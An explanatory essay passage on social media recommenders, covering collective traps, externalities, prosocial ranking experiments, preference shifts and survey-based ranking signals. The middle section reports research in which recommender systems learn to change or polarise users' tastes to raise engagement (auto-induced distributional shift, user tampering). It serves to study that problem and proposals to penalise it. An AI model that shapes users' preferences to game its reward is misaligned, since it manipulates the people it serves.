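Whether someone uses a platform at all also depends on what other people do. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later draw an amount at random and carry out the deal with students whose answers implied they would accept it.

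The students first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account while everyone else kept theirs. They then said how much they would need if the researchers had asked all other participating students at their university to deactivate too. Finally, they said what they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students to deactivate, themselves included. The researchers told them that this would happen if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up.

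| Average answer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| Leave when the others have been asked to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone leaves (users' answers) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone leaves (non-users' answers included) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The first row shows the standard measure of what a product is worth to its users, and by that measure both platforms are valuable. The values in the third row are negative. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid to have everyone leave.

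The answers fit together if being the only one without the app is worse than nobody having it. Let *u*(use, *X*) be a student's well-being when she uses the app and a share *X* of other students do too, and set her well-being to zero when nobody uses it. The price of leaving alone measures

*u*(use, *X*) − *u*(not use, *X*)

while the value to her of the app's existence is just *u*(use, *X*). The two are equal only if people without the app are unaffected by how many others have it. For TikTok, 55 = −24 − *u*(not use, *X*), so the average user would be $79 worse off as the only student without the app than in a world without it. The standard measure overstates her welfare by that $79.

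The next table reduces the university to two students and uses the TikTok averages. It takes $39 as the value of being the only user, which assumes that the joint deactivation would have emptied the app.

| | Ben uses TikTok | Ben doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana uses TikTok** | Ana −24, Ben −24 | Ana +39, Ben −79 |
| **Ana doesn't** | Ana −79, Ben +39 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

If Ben uses TikTok, Ana is $55 better off using it too. If he doesn't, she is still $39 better off using it. The same is true for Ben, so both use it, and each is $24 worse off than if neither did. Neither has weak self-control or misjudges anything. A platform that inferred their welfare from their behaviour would see two users who come back every day and would each demand $55 to stop.

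In Samuelson's terms, a choice reveals a preference only among the options a person can choose from. Ana's choice shows that she prefers using TikTok to being left out, but not how she ranks a campus without TikTok, because no student can choose that option alone.

### How firm is the evidence for a trap?

Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge most of the experiment's weaknesses. Only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who agreed may dislike social media more than those who declined. Participants in the Instagram survey thought a joint deactivation had about a 45% chance of happening. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence, so doubt about the deactivation probably didn't cause the result.

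Some students may also have been paying to stop others from wasting time on their phones, whatever the effect on themselves. To check this, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps and found that students placed a large positive value on those apps existing. This rules out a general dislike of phone apps, but it doesn't rule out disapproval of how others use their phones, because few people disapprove of a classmate looking up directions. In Bursztyn and colleagues' policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026), fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for staying on a platform they wished did not exist. Among such users, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave this reason.

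The brief is also inconsistent about which platform is the bigger trap. The payments indicate TikTok, but when asked directly, 57% of Instagram users and 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform. The evidence that many students feel trapped is therefore better than the evidence on how many. Some of the researchers have since founded a company, Nomo, that helps groups take time off social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the problem.

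The trap also means that a company can gain by making life worse for non-users. If TikTok made life without the app $10 worse, the cost of leaving alone would rise from $55 to $65, though no user would be better off. Bursztyn and colleagues' examples include hiding comments on TikTok, or full threads on X, from people without an account. *Bad Networks*, a mathematical study described in UNSW Business School's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)*, adds that such networks grow through "instigators", who join early for the status and put pressure on everyone else. The trap also explains why a small charge may achieve little. In the two-student table, a $20 charge for using TikTok would leave Ana at −44 if she stayed and −79 if she quit alone, so she would stay. Real students differ, and a small charge would presumably persuade some of them to leave.

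Experiments that randomise individuals can't detect a trap. Felton (2026) points out in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that they usually measure what happens when one person quits while her friends carry on, whereas critics worry about what happens when a whole generation joins. The small gains in well-being among people who deactivated Facebook or Instagram, described earlier, therefore don't show what would happen if everyone left. An ordinary A/B test has the same limitation, because users in one group have friends in the other.

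### Costs that fall on someone else

A student posts a clip of a classmate falling down the stairs. Suppose two hundred people watch it to the end and each gains 0.1 in enjoyment, for a total of 20, while the classmate loses 50. The platform logs two hundred complete plays and perhaps one report. Because X's formula counts only each viewer's own predicted report, it would lower the clip in the classmate's feed but not in anyone else's. Moderators might remove the clip, but the ranking does not count her loss.

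Political posts can do similar harm, though less to each person. A reader may sincerely enjoy an attack on the other party and become a little colder towards neighbours who vote for that party. People also learn from a feed what others will tolerate. According to Northwestern University, users of the engagement feed in the Bluesky experiment underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. The researchers had not expected an error in that direction.

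Authors also respond to what a feed rewards. Someone who posted both the dog photo and the claim about cyclists from the earlier example would soon notice which one reached more people. If thousands of authors draw the same lesson, a reader's feed will contain more provocation even though her tastes haven't changed, because the ranker can only choose from what people post. An experiment that shows a few thousand users a better feed can't measure this effect, because authors have no reason to change their posts for such a small audience.

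*Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) tested how creators respond to popularity in an experiment where people selected and altered images. Those who could see how often others had copied each image made smaller changes to existing images. The collection became less diverse, and new ideas appeared more slowly. The images were also less creative and attractive at first, though this may have reversed later, perhaps because the counts kept good innovations from being lost. Instagram once experimented with hiding public like counts, in part to make the app less of a competition, but it made the change optional, so a user who hides her own count still competes with everyone who doesn't.

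### Ranking by a social criterion

A platform could include effects on other people in the ranking itself. One proposal, often called bridging, favours posts that people on both sides of a political divide approve of. A simple version multiplies the two sides' approval rates instead of averaging them:

| Post | Left approves | Right approves | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a right-wing senator | 90% | 20% | 55% | 0.18 |
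| Report on repairs in a flooded town | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The attack scores higher on average approval, but the report scores higher on the product of the two sides' approval rates. The product rises most when a post gains approval from the side that likes it less, so an author gains little by pleasing the other side even more. But an accurate exposé of the senator's corruption might get the same 90% and 20% approval as a petty insult, and the two would then get the same score.

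Another approach is to identify harmful posts by their content. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X in the summer before the 2024 American election, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as polarising if it expressed at least four. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

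The 1,256 participants used X normally for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved polarising posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

| | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
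| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

A two-degree change is about as much as Americans' feelings towards the other party have cooled over three years. The effects on emotion had faded by the final survey. The effects on warmth are uncertain, since the plausible range for the first group is 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Oddly, a 23% increase in exposure had as large an effect as a 91% cut. Extra hostility may do more harm than removing it does good, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare. Nobody knows how long the change lasts. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist who was not involved, told Scientific American that it could fade or build up over time.

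The 2024 version reports no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes, but The Decoder says that participants with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but polarising ones didn't attract more than moderate ones. This suggests that engagement ranking on X in 2024 favoured politics in general, while the earlier Twitter audit found that it favoured angrier political posts.

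### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people randomly assigned to one of five new rankers. The sample, including the control group, was 9,386 people. The study measured polarisation with an index of how people feel about the two parties and whether they would be comfortable with friends from the other side.

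| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Swapped political posts for ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Swapped political posts for ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
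| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 SD |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, with a combined effect of −0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. Part of this came from people cooling towards their own party, which makes the result less appealing than the total suggests. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. They had named ten main outcomes in advance, and the result on polarisation passed only the usual 5% threshold, so it could be a chance finding. But Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect with a different method, which makes chance less likely.

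Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Better social results therefore don't always come with lower engagement. On X, only Diverse Approval, the closest of the five to the approval formula above, reduced use.

People with the new rankers also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. If the benefits are real, these users gave up a little enjoyment, and the people they felt warmer towards gained. Ranking by each person's own preferences, revealed or reflective, would tend to prevent this trade, even when it was worthwhile for the group as a whole.

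Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people who post would adapt what they write and because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones. That is plausible, but people might also learn to make their posts sound compassionate so that a classifier scores them highly, much as they learned to bait readers into replying.

### Who chooses the criterion?

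Someone has to decide that warmth towards the other party is good and that a given post endangers it. Piccardi and colleagues' list shows how open to dispute these judgments can be. A voter may oppose a bipartisan deal because it is a bad deal, and a post that calls for breaking off talks with an authoritarian party may be right. A company or government that could rank such posts lower in millions of people's feeds would have a lot of power over political argument. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their aims raise "serious ethical and political questions", and say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it.

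Defenders of social criteria can reply that engagement ranking involves the same kind of decision. Someone at X chooses the weights and keeps changing them, and even a chronological feed favours frequent posters. No ranking is neutral, so bridging can't be rejected just because a person chose its criterion.

The reply is correct, but some choices are still more acceptable than others. A weight on likes is arbitrary, but the likes come from users, whereas a list of eight harmful attitudes reflects the judgement of whoever wrote it about what people should say. Approval across divides falls somewhere in between, because users can supply the approval but someone must still choose which divide matters. A formula built around Democrats and Republicans may ignore people who belong to neither.

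Platforms could leave the choice to each user. Chenyan Jia, one of Piccardi's co-authors, told Northeastern University that she hopes the research will give people a greater sense of control over their own feeds. Leaving the choice to users would address the worry about imposed values but do little about externalities. The people who most enjoy attacks on the other party would have the least reason to switch, and the classmate on the stairs can change only her own settings.

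## Do recommenders change the preferences they learn from?

A recommender infers a user's tastes from her reactions to the items it shows her, and those items can change her tastes. Her reactions then become training data for choosing what to show her next. This differs from an economist studying a shopper's receipts, because the economist doesn't control what the shop stocks.

A recommender that learns from clicks on the videos it chose to show can misjudge a user's tastes even if they never change. Suppose she clicks on one in ten cooking videos and one in ten cycling videos. If 80% of the videos on her screen are about cooking and 20% are about cycling, 80% of her clicks will go to cooking, and a model that counts clicks will estimate that she prefers cooking. Dividing clicks by displays corrects the mistake, because both rates are 10%. But if watching cooking videos raises her click rate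 for them to 15%, the same calculation accurately measures her new taste without separating out the recommender's influence on it.

### Ten recommendations in a row

Suppose a system makes ten recommendations to a user and receives a reward for her engagement with each. A niche video always yields a reward of 0.6. The first outrage post yields 0.5, and each one she sees strengthens her taste for outrage, so the next yields 0.05 more.

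| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | … | Step 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche videos | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | … | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| Outrage, by her tastes at the time | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | … | 0.95 | 7.25 |
| Outrage, by her first tastes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | … | 0.50 | 5.0 |

A short-sighted learner, which maximises only the next reward, shows a niche video because it earns 0.6, against 0.5 for an outrage post. Her tastes stay the same, so it does this ten times and earns 6.0. A long-horizon learner, which maximises the total reward, shows outrage posts throughout. It earns less than the short-sighted learner in the first two steps but 7.25 in total. By her original tastes, those ten posts are worth only 5.0, compared with 6.0 for ten niche videos.

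Showing outrage gives a higher total only for a learner that looks more than five steps ahead, since both options total 3.0 over five steps. But a short horizon gives limited protection. If the system shows her three outrage posts while trying out unfamiliar content, the next one is worth 0.65, and from then on even a learner with a short horizon shows outrage.

### How a system could learn to shift tastes

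A model that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when training will favour changing the users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. On a news site, this includes changes in what readers like and in who the readers are, since inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away.

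Training that rewards only immediate results normally doesn't reward a recommender for changing its users, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues found that a seemingly harmless addition to the training can do so. They simulated a news recommender in which showing a type of article always increased the reader's interest in it. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a model side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only to predict the next click. Accuracy rose faster than under ordinary training, but readers' interests also shifted faster and further, probably because selection favoured copies that had made their readers predictable.

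The researchers had built the shift into the simulation, so they showed only that selection enlarged it, and only among models that were more than 60% accurate. They also tried moving the copies between groups of readers, so that no copy could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in two simpler tests but not in the news simulation.

A/B tests select between versions in much the same way. Suppose a company compares two rankers that don't plan ahead, one of which happens to show outrage content three times at the start. Over ten steps, that ranker scores 7.25 and the other scores 6.0, so the company ships the first one, even though nobody there meant to change anyone's tastes.

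Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) study a system that plans ahead in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes recommends something it would not have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on tastes. The long-horizon learner above meets this definition because it would show niche videos if outrage always earned 0.5.

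In one simulation, a simple reinforcement learner recommended 30 articles in a row to each reader, choosing each article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One reader began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Based on research in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's own, each right-wing article made this reader more likely to click on left-wing ones. The learner developed a three-phase strategy. It tested the reader's tastes for about a quarter of the session, spent the next quarter mostly on right-wing articles that the reader rarely clicked on, and then recommended left-wing articles, which the reader now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It couldn't shift centrists' tastes, and recommended what they already liked.

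A crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Polarising readers was therefore hardly necessary, but the learner arrived at that strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. Their simulation shows that a system can learn to tamper with preferences when doing so has a strong and regular effect, though real readers respond less regularly. Companies do use reinforcement learning, as Kuaishou does for its notifications, but rewarding a model for what happens within one session does little to train it to shape tastes over months.

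### Amplification without planning

Tastes can also intensify when no part of the system plans ahead. In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) describe a model they developed at Facebook. The recommender scores each item for each user and is more likely to show high-scoring items. After each round, the user drifts slightly towards recommended items that suit her and away from those that don't. The researchers show that, without outside intervention, even a mild drift continues indefinitely, moving her chance of liking an item towards 1 if she leaned towards it at the start and towards 0 if she leaned away. This happens faster when the recommender keeps closely to its highest-scoring items than when it samples more widely.

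They also ran an experiment on a large video recommender. The platform ranked videos with borderline nudity lower for users who had consistently seen a lot of them. Exposure fell, but overall engagement rose by 2%. If these users had come to want the videos as much as the earlier ranking implied, engagement should have fallen. The system had probably inferred too much from earlier clicks, in which case the feedback loop had distorted the feed more than it had changed the users' tastes.

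### Penalising a shift

A company that wanted to avoid changing people's tastes would need to predict the change before releasing a new recommender. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose training a model on ordinary logs of what users were shown and what they chose. They use the model to estimate how users' tastes change, and then simulate users interacting with the new recommender.

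The harder problem is to decide which shifts are bad. The researchers avoid defining bad shifts and instead name two reference points that they consider fairly safe: the user's first tastes, and the tastes she would have developed with a random feed. They then value her choices by each of these as well as by her current tastes, and reward the recommender for the sum. In their simulation, this had a large effect:

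| Recommender | Value by current tastes | By first tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, trained on the sum | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The loss of engagement is about 8% compared with the short-sighted recommender and 30% compared with the unrestrained long-horizon one. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company would notice a 30% drop. They also designed the simulation so that shifting users' tastes would increase engagement, and their random feed is a questionable standard for natural change because it shapes tastes too.

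The size of the penalty also matters. In the ten-step example, suppose a random feed would have left the user's tastes unchanged. The three values then add up to 18.0 for niche videos and 17.25 for outrage, so the penalty works. But if the session is longer and her taste for outrage keeps growing at the same rate, outrage has the higher total again after 13 steps, because the gain from shifting her tastes grows faster than the penalty.

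### Whose tastes count when tastes move?

The ten-step example has no single right answer until someone decides which version of the user should judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight ways to decide. Applying three of them to the example gives:

| Tastes used to judge | Ten niche videos | Ten outrage posts |
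|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each step | 6.0 | 7.25 |
| Those she starts with | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Those she ends with | 6.0 | 10.0 |

The last figure is so high because an outrage post is worth 1.0 to her after ten exposures. A system has the most to gain from changing her tastes when outcomes are scored by her final tastes. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement in effect score each step by the user's tastes at that step.

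Serving a user's first tastes would prevent welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones, although it looks safer. If we replace the outrage posts with opera recordings, the same numbers describe someone who learns to love opera. To distinguish the two cases, we need a view about which changes she would endorse on reflection. A system that serves first tastes may also still change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his first preferences would push him into that life and keep him there.

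Other options are to use the tastes she would have had without the system, to forbid any influence on her tastes, to consider only the next step, or to pick one set of tastes as correct. The most cautious option accepts a recommender only if it is at least as good as having no recommender, judged by every set of tastes the user could come to have. If she would have watched niche videos anyway, this rules out every outrage post, because her first tastes rank it below the video it replaces. It also rules out the opera, so the recommender can do nothing for her. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight options either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They remain fairly optimistic, because people can, without a theory, help friends whose wishes change.

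### Users who steer the system

Logged behaviour can also change because users deliberately act against their momentary tastes. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports a laboratory experiment with music recommendations. Participants' behaviour differed significantly depending on what the researchers told them about the algorithm and about whether they would get personalised recommendations later. In a survey afterwards, participants described acting similarly on the platforms they use, sometimes to help the algorithm and sometimes to hide information from it.

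*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that users will mostly pick whatever they like best, with limited strategic behaviour. The experiment doesn't refute this, because telling people how an algorithm works prompts them to think about the algorithm. Someone choosing a playlist for the month may well consider how her choices will affect later recommendations, but a tired viewer at midnight probably won't.

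People also try to influence what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* surveyed 100 platform users and found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to do this. On TikTok, readers have organised to boost books by marginalised authors. The paper's model explains how this could work. A recommender with limited data keeps only the strongest patterns in its table of users and items. If most readers like thrillers or romances and a few like poetry, it may drop the poetry pattern and recommend thrillers to everyone who reads poems. If enough thriller fans pretend to like a poetry book, the pattern becomes strong enough to keep. If they pretend too much, the system will treat them as poetry readers.

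The researchers tested the idea by training a language model on reading records from the website Goodreads to recommend young-adult books. They added a few false entries for niche titles to the records of 80% of the readers who mainly liked bestsellers. Recommendations for readers who preferred niche books improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. A platform that maximises engagement also benefits, because the protesters add interactions. But someone with fake accounts could use the same method to make the system recommend a book less, even if people like it.

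### Changed habits

People behave differently when their feed changes. During the 2020 American election, researchers moved a sample of Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, reports that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But these are responses to a different feed, and they would show a change in habits only if they persisted after the algorithmic feed returned.

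The best evidence that changes in use persist comes from two experiments described earlier, one on celebrity sleep videos and one on payments for using social media less. In both, the change lasted for several weeks after the intervention ended. In the sleep video experiment, however, the recommender had also learned during the intervention, so the lasting change may have come partly from people's habits and partly from the recommendations.

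*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) isolated the recommender's effect by using automated accounts, which have no habits of their own. The accounts first watched the videos that a real viewer of far-right news had watched, then switched to moderate news. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 moderate videos, whether the earlier history contained 30 videos or 120. They lasted longer on the home page, especially after the longer history.

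In another experiment, four accounts watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One continued with that person's next 60 videos, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, such as always playing the top suggestion. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it. This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube was pushing viewers towards extremes in 2021 and 2022. But the experiment can't show where those preferences came from, because the real viewers had been getting recommendations for years before their recorded histories began.

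### Changed follows

Following an account has a lasting effect, because its posts keep arriving until the user unfollows it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that studied this in the summer of 2023. The researchers paid American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. About a quarter had used the chronological feed before, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

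| Effect, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | No clear change |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | No clear change |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | No clear change |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | No clear change |
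| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No clear change | No clear change |

The algorithmic feed contained more posts by political activists than the chronological feed and less than half as many by news organisations. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3%. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. Those feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed.

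This is the clearest evidence that a recommender can change its own later inputs, though the numbers are small. Only about 550 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed. Of those who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of the others, a difference of about ten people. The new follows also don't prove that tastes changed, because some people may always have liked such accounts and only discovered them through the algorithm.

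### Changed beliefs

The opinions in the table did change, which is harder to explain by discovery. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched the algorithm on considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't switch. Republicans and independents seem to account for the effects, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

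Earlier experiments had found nothing similar. The 2020 study of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram detected no effect on political attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers reduced what 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, with no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility between parties and belief in false claims. Reducing reshared posts didn't change attitudes either, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

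Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that each of these studies took something away from people who had already used the algorithm, perhaps for years. If the algorithm has most of its effect early, by changing whom people follow, removing it later will do little. Their own null result for switching the algorithm off fits this account. A small sample doesn't explain that result, because it came from the larger group, about 3,800 people.

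However, the people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways that affect how they react to an algorithm. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality. Because they surveyed people at the end of the seven weeks, the study also doesn't show whether the new opinions last once the algorithm is switched off. A direct test would be to switch the algorithm on for a random group, switch it off again and survey them some months later.

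The lack of an effect on YouTube needs a different explanation, because those experiments added slanted recommendations. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 people using a site built to look like YouTube. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos from menus that were either balanced or mostly on the same side as the video they had just watched. The slanted menus changed what people watched and for how long, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The fourth experiment assigned people increasingly extreme videos and also found little effect. The sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, compared with seven weeks in the X experiment, and Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from longer exposure or on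 a small number of vulnerable people.

The 2020 study also leaves out how authors adapt to what a feed rewards. Milli and colleagues point out that this adaptation could change attitudes indirectly.

Nobody has shown user tampering on a real platform. X's algorithm could have shifted opinions because conservative activists' posts attracted engagement in 2023, even if the system had not learned that changing people's views would bring more clicks later. Proving tampering under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition would require comparing the recommender with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on tastes. Outsiders can't make that comparison from a feed. A platform could approximate it by training a second recommender on simulated users with fixed tastes and checking where their recommendations differ.

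## Can surveys, longer horizons and user controls repair the signal?

Clicks and watch time reflect what a user wants, but also what the platform showed her and how easy it was to keep watching. The most direct remedy is to ask her what she wanted. But users answer few survey questions, and a ranker has to score every candidate video, so companies train models to predict how users would have answered.

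### From a few answers to every video

Meta uses such a model, called the User True Interest Survey (UTIS), on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Each day, in some randomly chosen viewing sessions, Meta asks viewers a single question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers because some kinds of people respond more often than others, then converts each one to a yes or no.

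The main ranking model predicts what a viewer will do with each video, such as like or share it. UTIS is a small extra layer that takes these predictions and information about the viewer and the video as inputs, and learns which combinations go with a "yes". The main model makes its predictions for every candidate, so UTIS can estimate an answer even for videos that no viewer has rated. The final ranking gives videos with high estimates a modest boost and moves those with low estimates down. Meta also uses the estimates earlier, to decide which candidates to fetch.

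The engineers compared UTIS with an older rule of thumb for guessing people's interests. Precision, the share of a model's picks that viewers rated as a match, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of all matches that the model picked, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. These figures fit together only if about 39% of the rated videos were matches, which gives roughly the following results for every 1,000 videos:

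| | Old rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Picked, and a match | 178 | 260 |
| Picked, but not a match | 191 | 151 |
| Missed matches | 215 | 133 |

The old rule was right slightly less often than a model that rejected every video, which would have been right 61% of the time. UTIS is much better, though more than a third of its picks are still wrong.

In an A/B test with over 10 million users, UTIS raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4%, cut low ratings by 6.84% and raised total engagement by 5.2%. Viewers gave these ratings after watching, so the test is good evidence that the new feed suited their interests better, but weaker evidence about their welfare. The man who is three episodes into a crime series at midnight could truthfully answer that the series matches his interests a great deal. UTIS also relies heavily on predicted behaviour. It gives two videos with the same inputs the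 same score, even if viewers would be glad to have watched one and regret watching the other.

Companies were using surveys in this way before UTIS. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarised a day of discussion among 18 people from industry and academia. Five of the seven platforms that took part already used survey answers about individual items. One reported that its predictions of these answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real ones, so they explained about 4% of the variation.

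Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale. YouTube responded by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". Companies can also choose a question for the ranking it produces. Former Facebook employees have said the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. Reducing misinformation may be a worthy goal, but the survey then served partly to justify a decision the company had already made. Honest answers can also have unwelcome effects. In the Twitter audit, the feed built from people's stated wishes reduced hostility mainly by dropping posts from the other side.

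### Subtracting length and habit

YouTube's engineers have tried to learn more from the behaviour they already record. Nearly everyone finishes a ten-second video, so finishing one is weak evidence that the viewer liked it. Some people tap "like" on almost everything and others never do. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for YouTube Shorts that separates the effects of factors such as video length and liking habits from the viewer's interest in a particular video.

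One part of the model, the baseline, receives only the video's length, the user's general tendencies and the context of the session. From these it predicts how likely she is to finish, like, skip or dislike a video. The other part receives all the available information, but training rewards it only for explaining what the baseline can't. The model then adds the two parts together:

log-odds of an action = baseline + advantage

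Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | 10-second video | 60-second video |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline chance of finishing | 80% (odds of 4) | 20% (odds of 0.25) |
| Predicted chance for this user and video | 83% (odds of 5) | 33% (odds of 0.5) |
| Odds compared with baseline | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| Advantage (logarithm of the line above) | 0.22 | 0.69 |

The user is far more likely to finish the short video, so a ranker that used completion would favour it. A ranker that used the advantage would favour the longer video, because that one does better relative to what its length and her habits would predict.

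Chang and colleagues also divide the advantage into three factors. Consumption is how much of a video someone takes in, response is how likely they are to react at all, and valence is whether their reaction is favourable. Three people who watch a long video to the end have the same watch time, even if one then scrolls on, one taps "like" and one taps "dislike". To keep the factors distinct, the researchers model watching as depending on consumption alone, and likes, dislikes and survey answers as depending on response and valence.

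The final score uses consumption and valence but leaves out response, because a tendency to react is not evidence of liking until we know whether the reaction is positive or negative. X's formula does not distinguish positive replies from negative ones.

The new model predicted likes and dislikes better than YouTube's previous one, but it predicted completed views slightly worse. It did better on videos longer than a minute and worse on short ones, where the old model could do well by assuming that people would finish. In a 14-day A/B test, it raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. Chang and colleagues don't explain how YouTube calculates that measure, so it is hard to know how much more people enjoyed themselves. They also say in a footnote that "value" in their model does not mean long-term value to the user.

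Subtracting a person's habit makes it easier to compare videos for them, but it can't show whether the habit is good for them. The woman who watches two hours of videos every night has a high baseline. The model can find the videos she likes best relative to that baseline, but the score can't show whether she would be happier with thirty minutes. A prank video that she watches for longer than expected would also score well on consumption, and the model would mark it down only if people like her disliked such videos or rated them poorly in a survey.

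### Return visits

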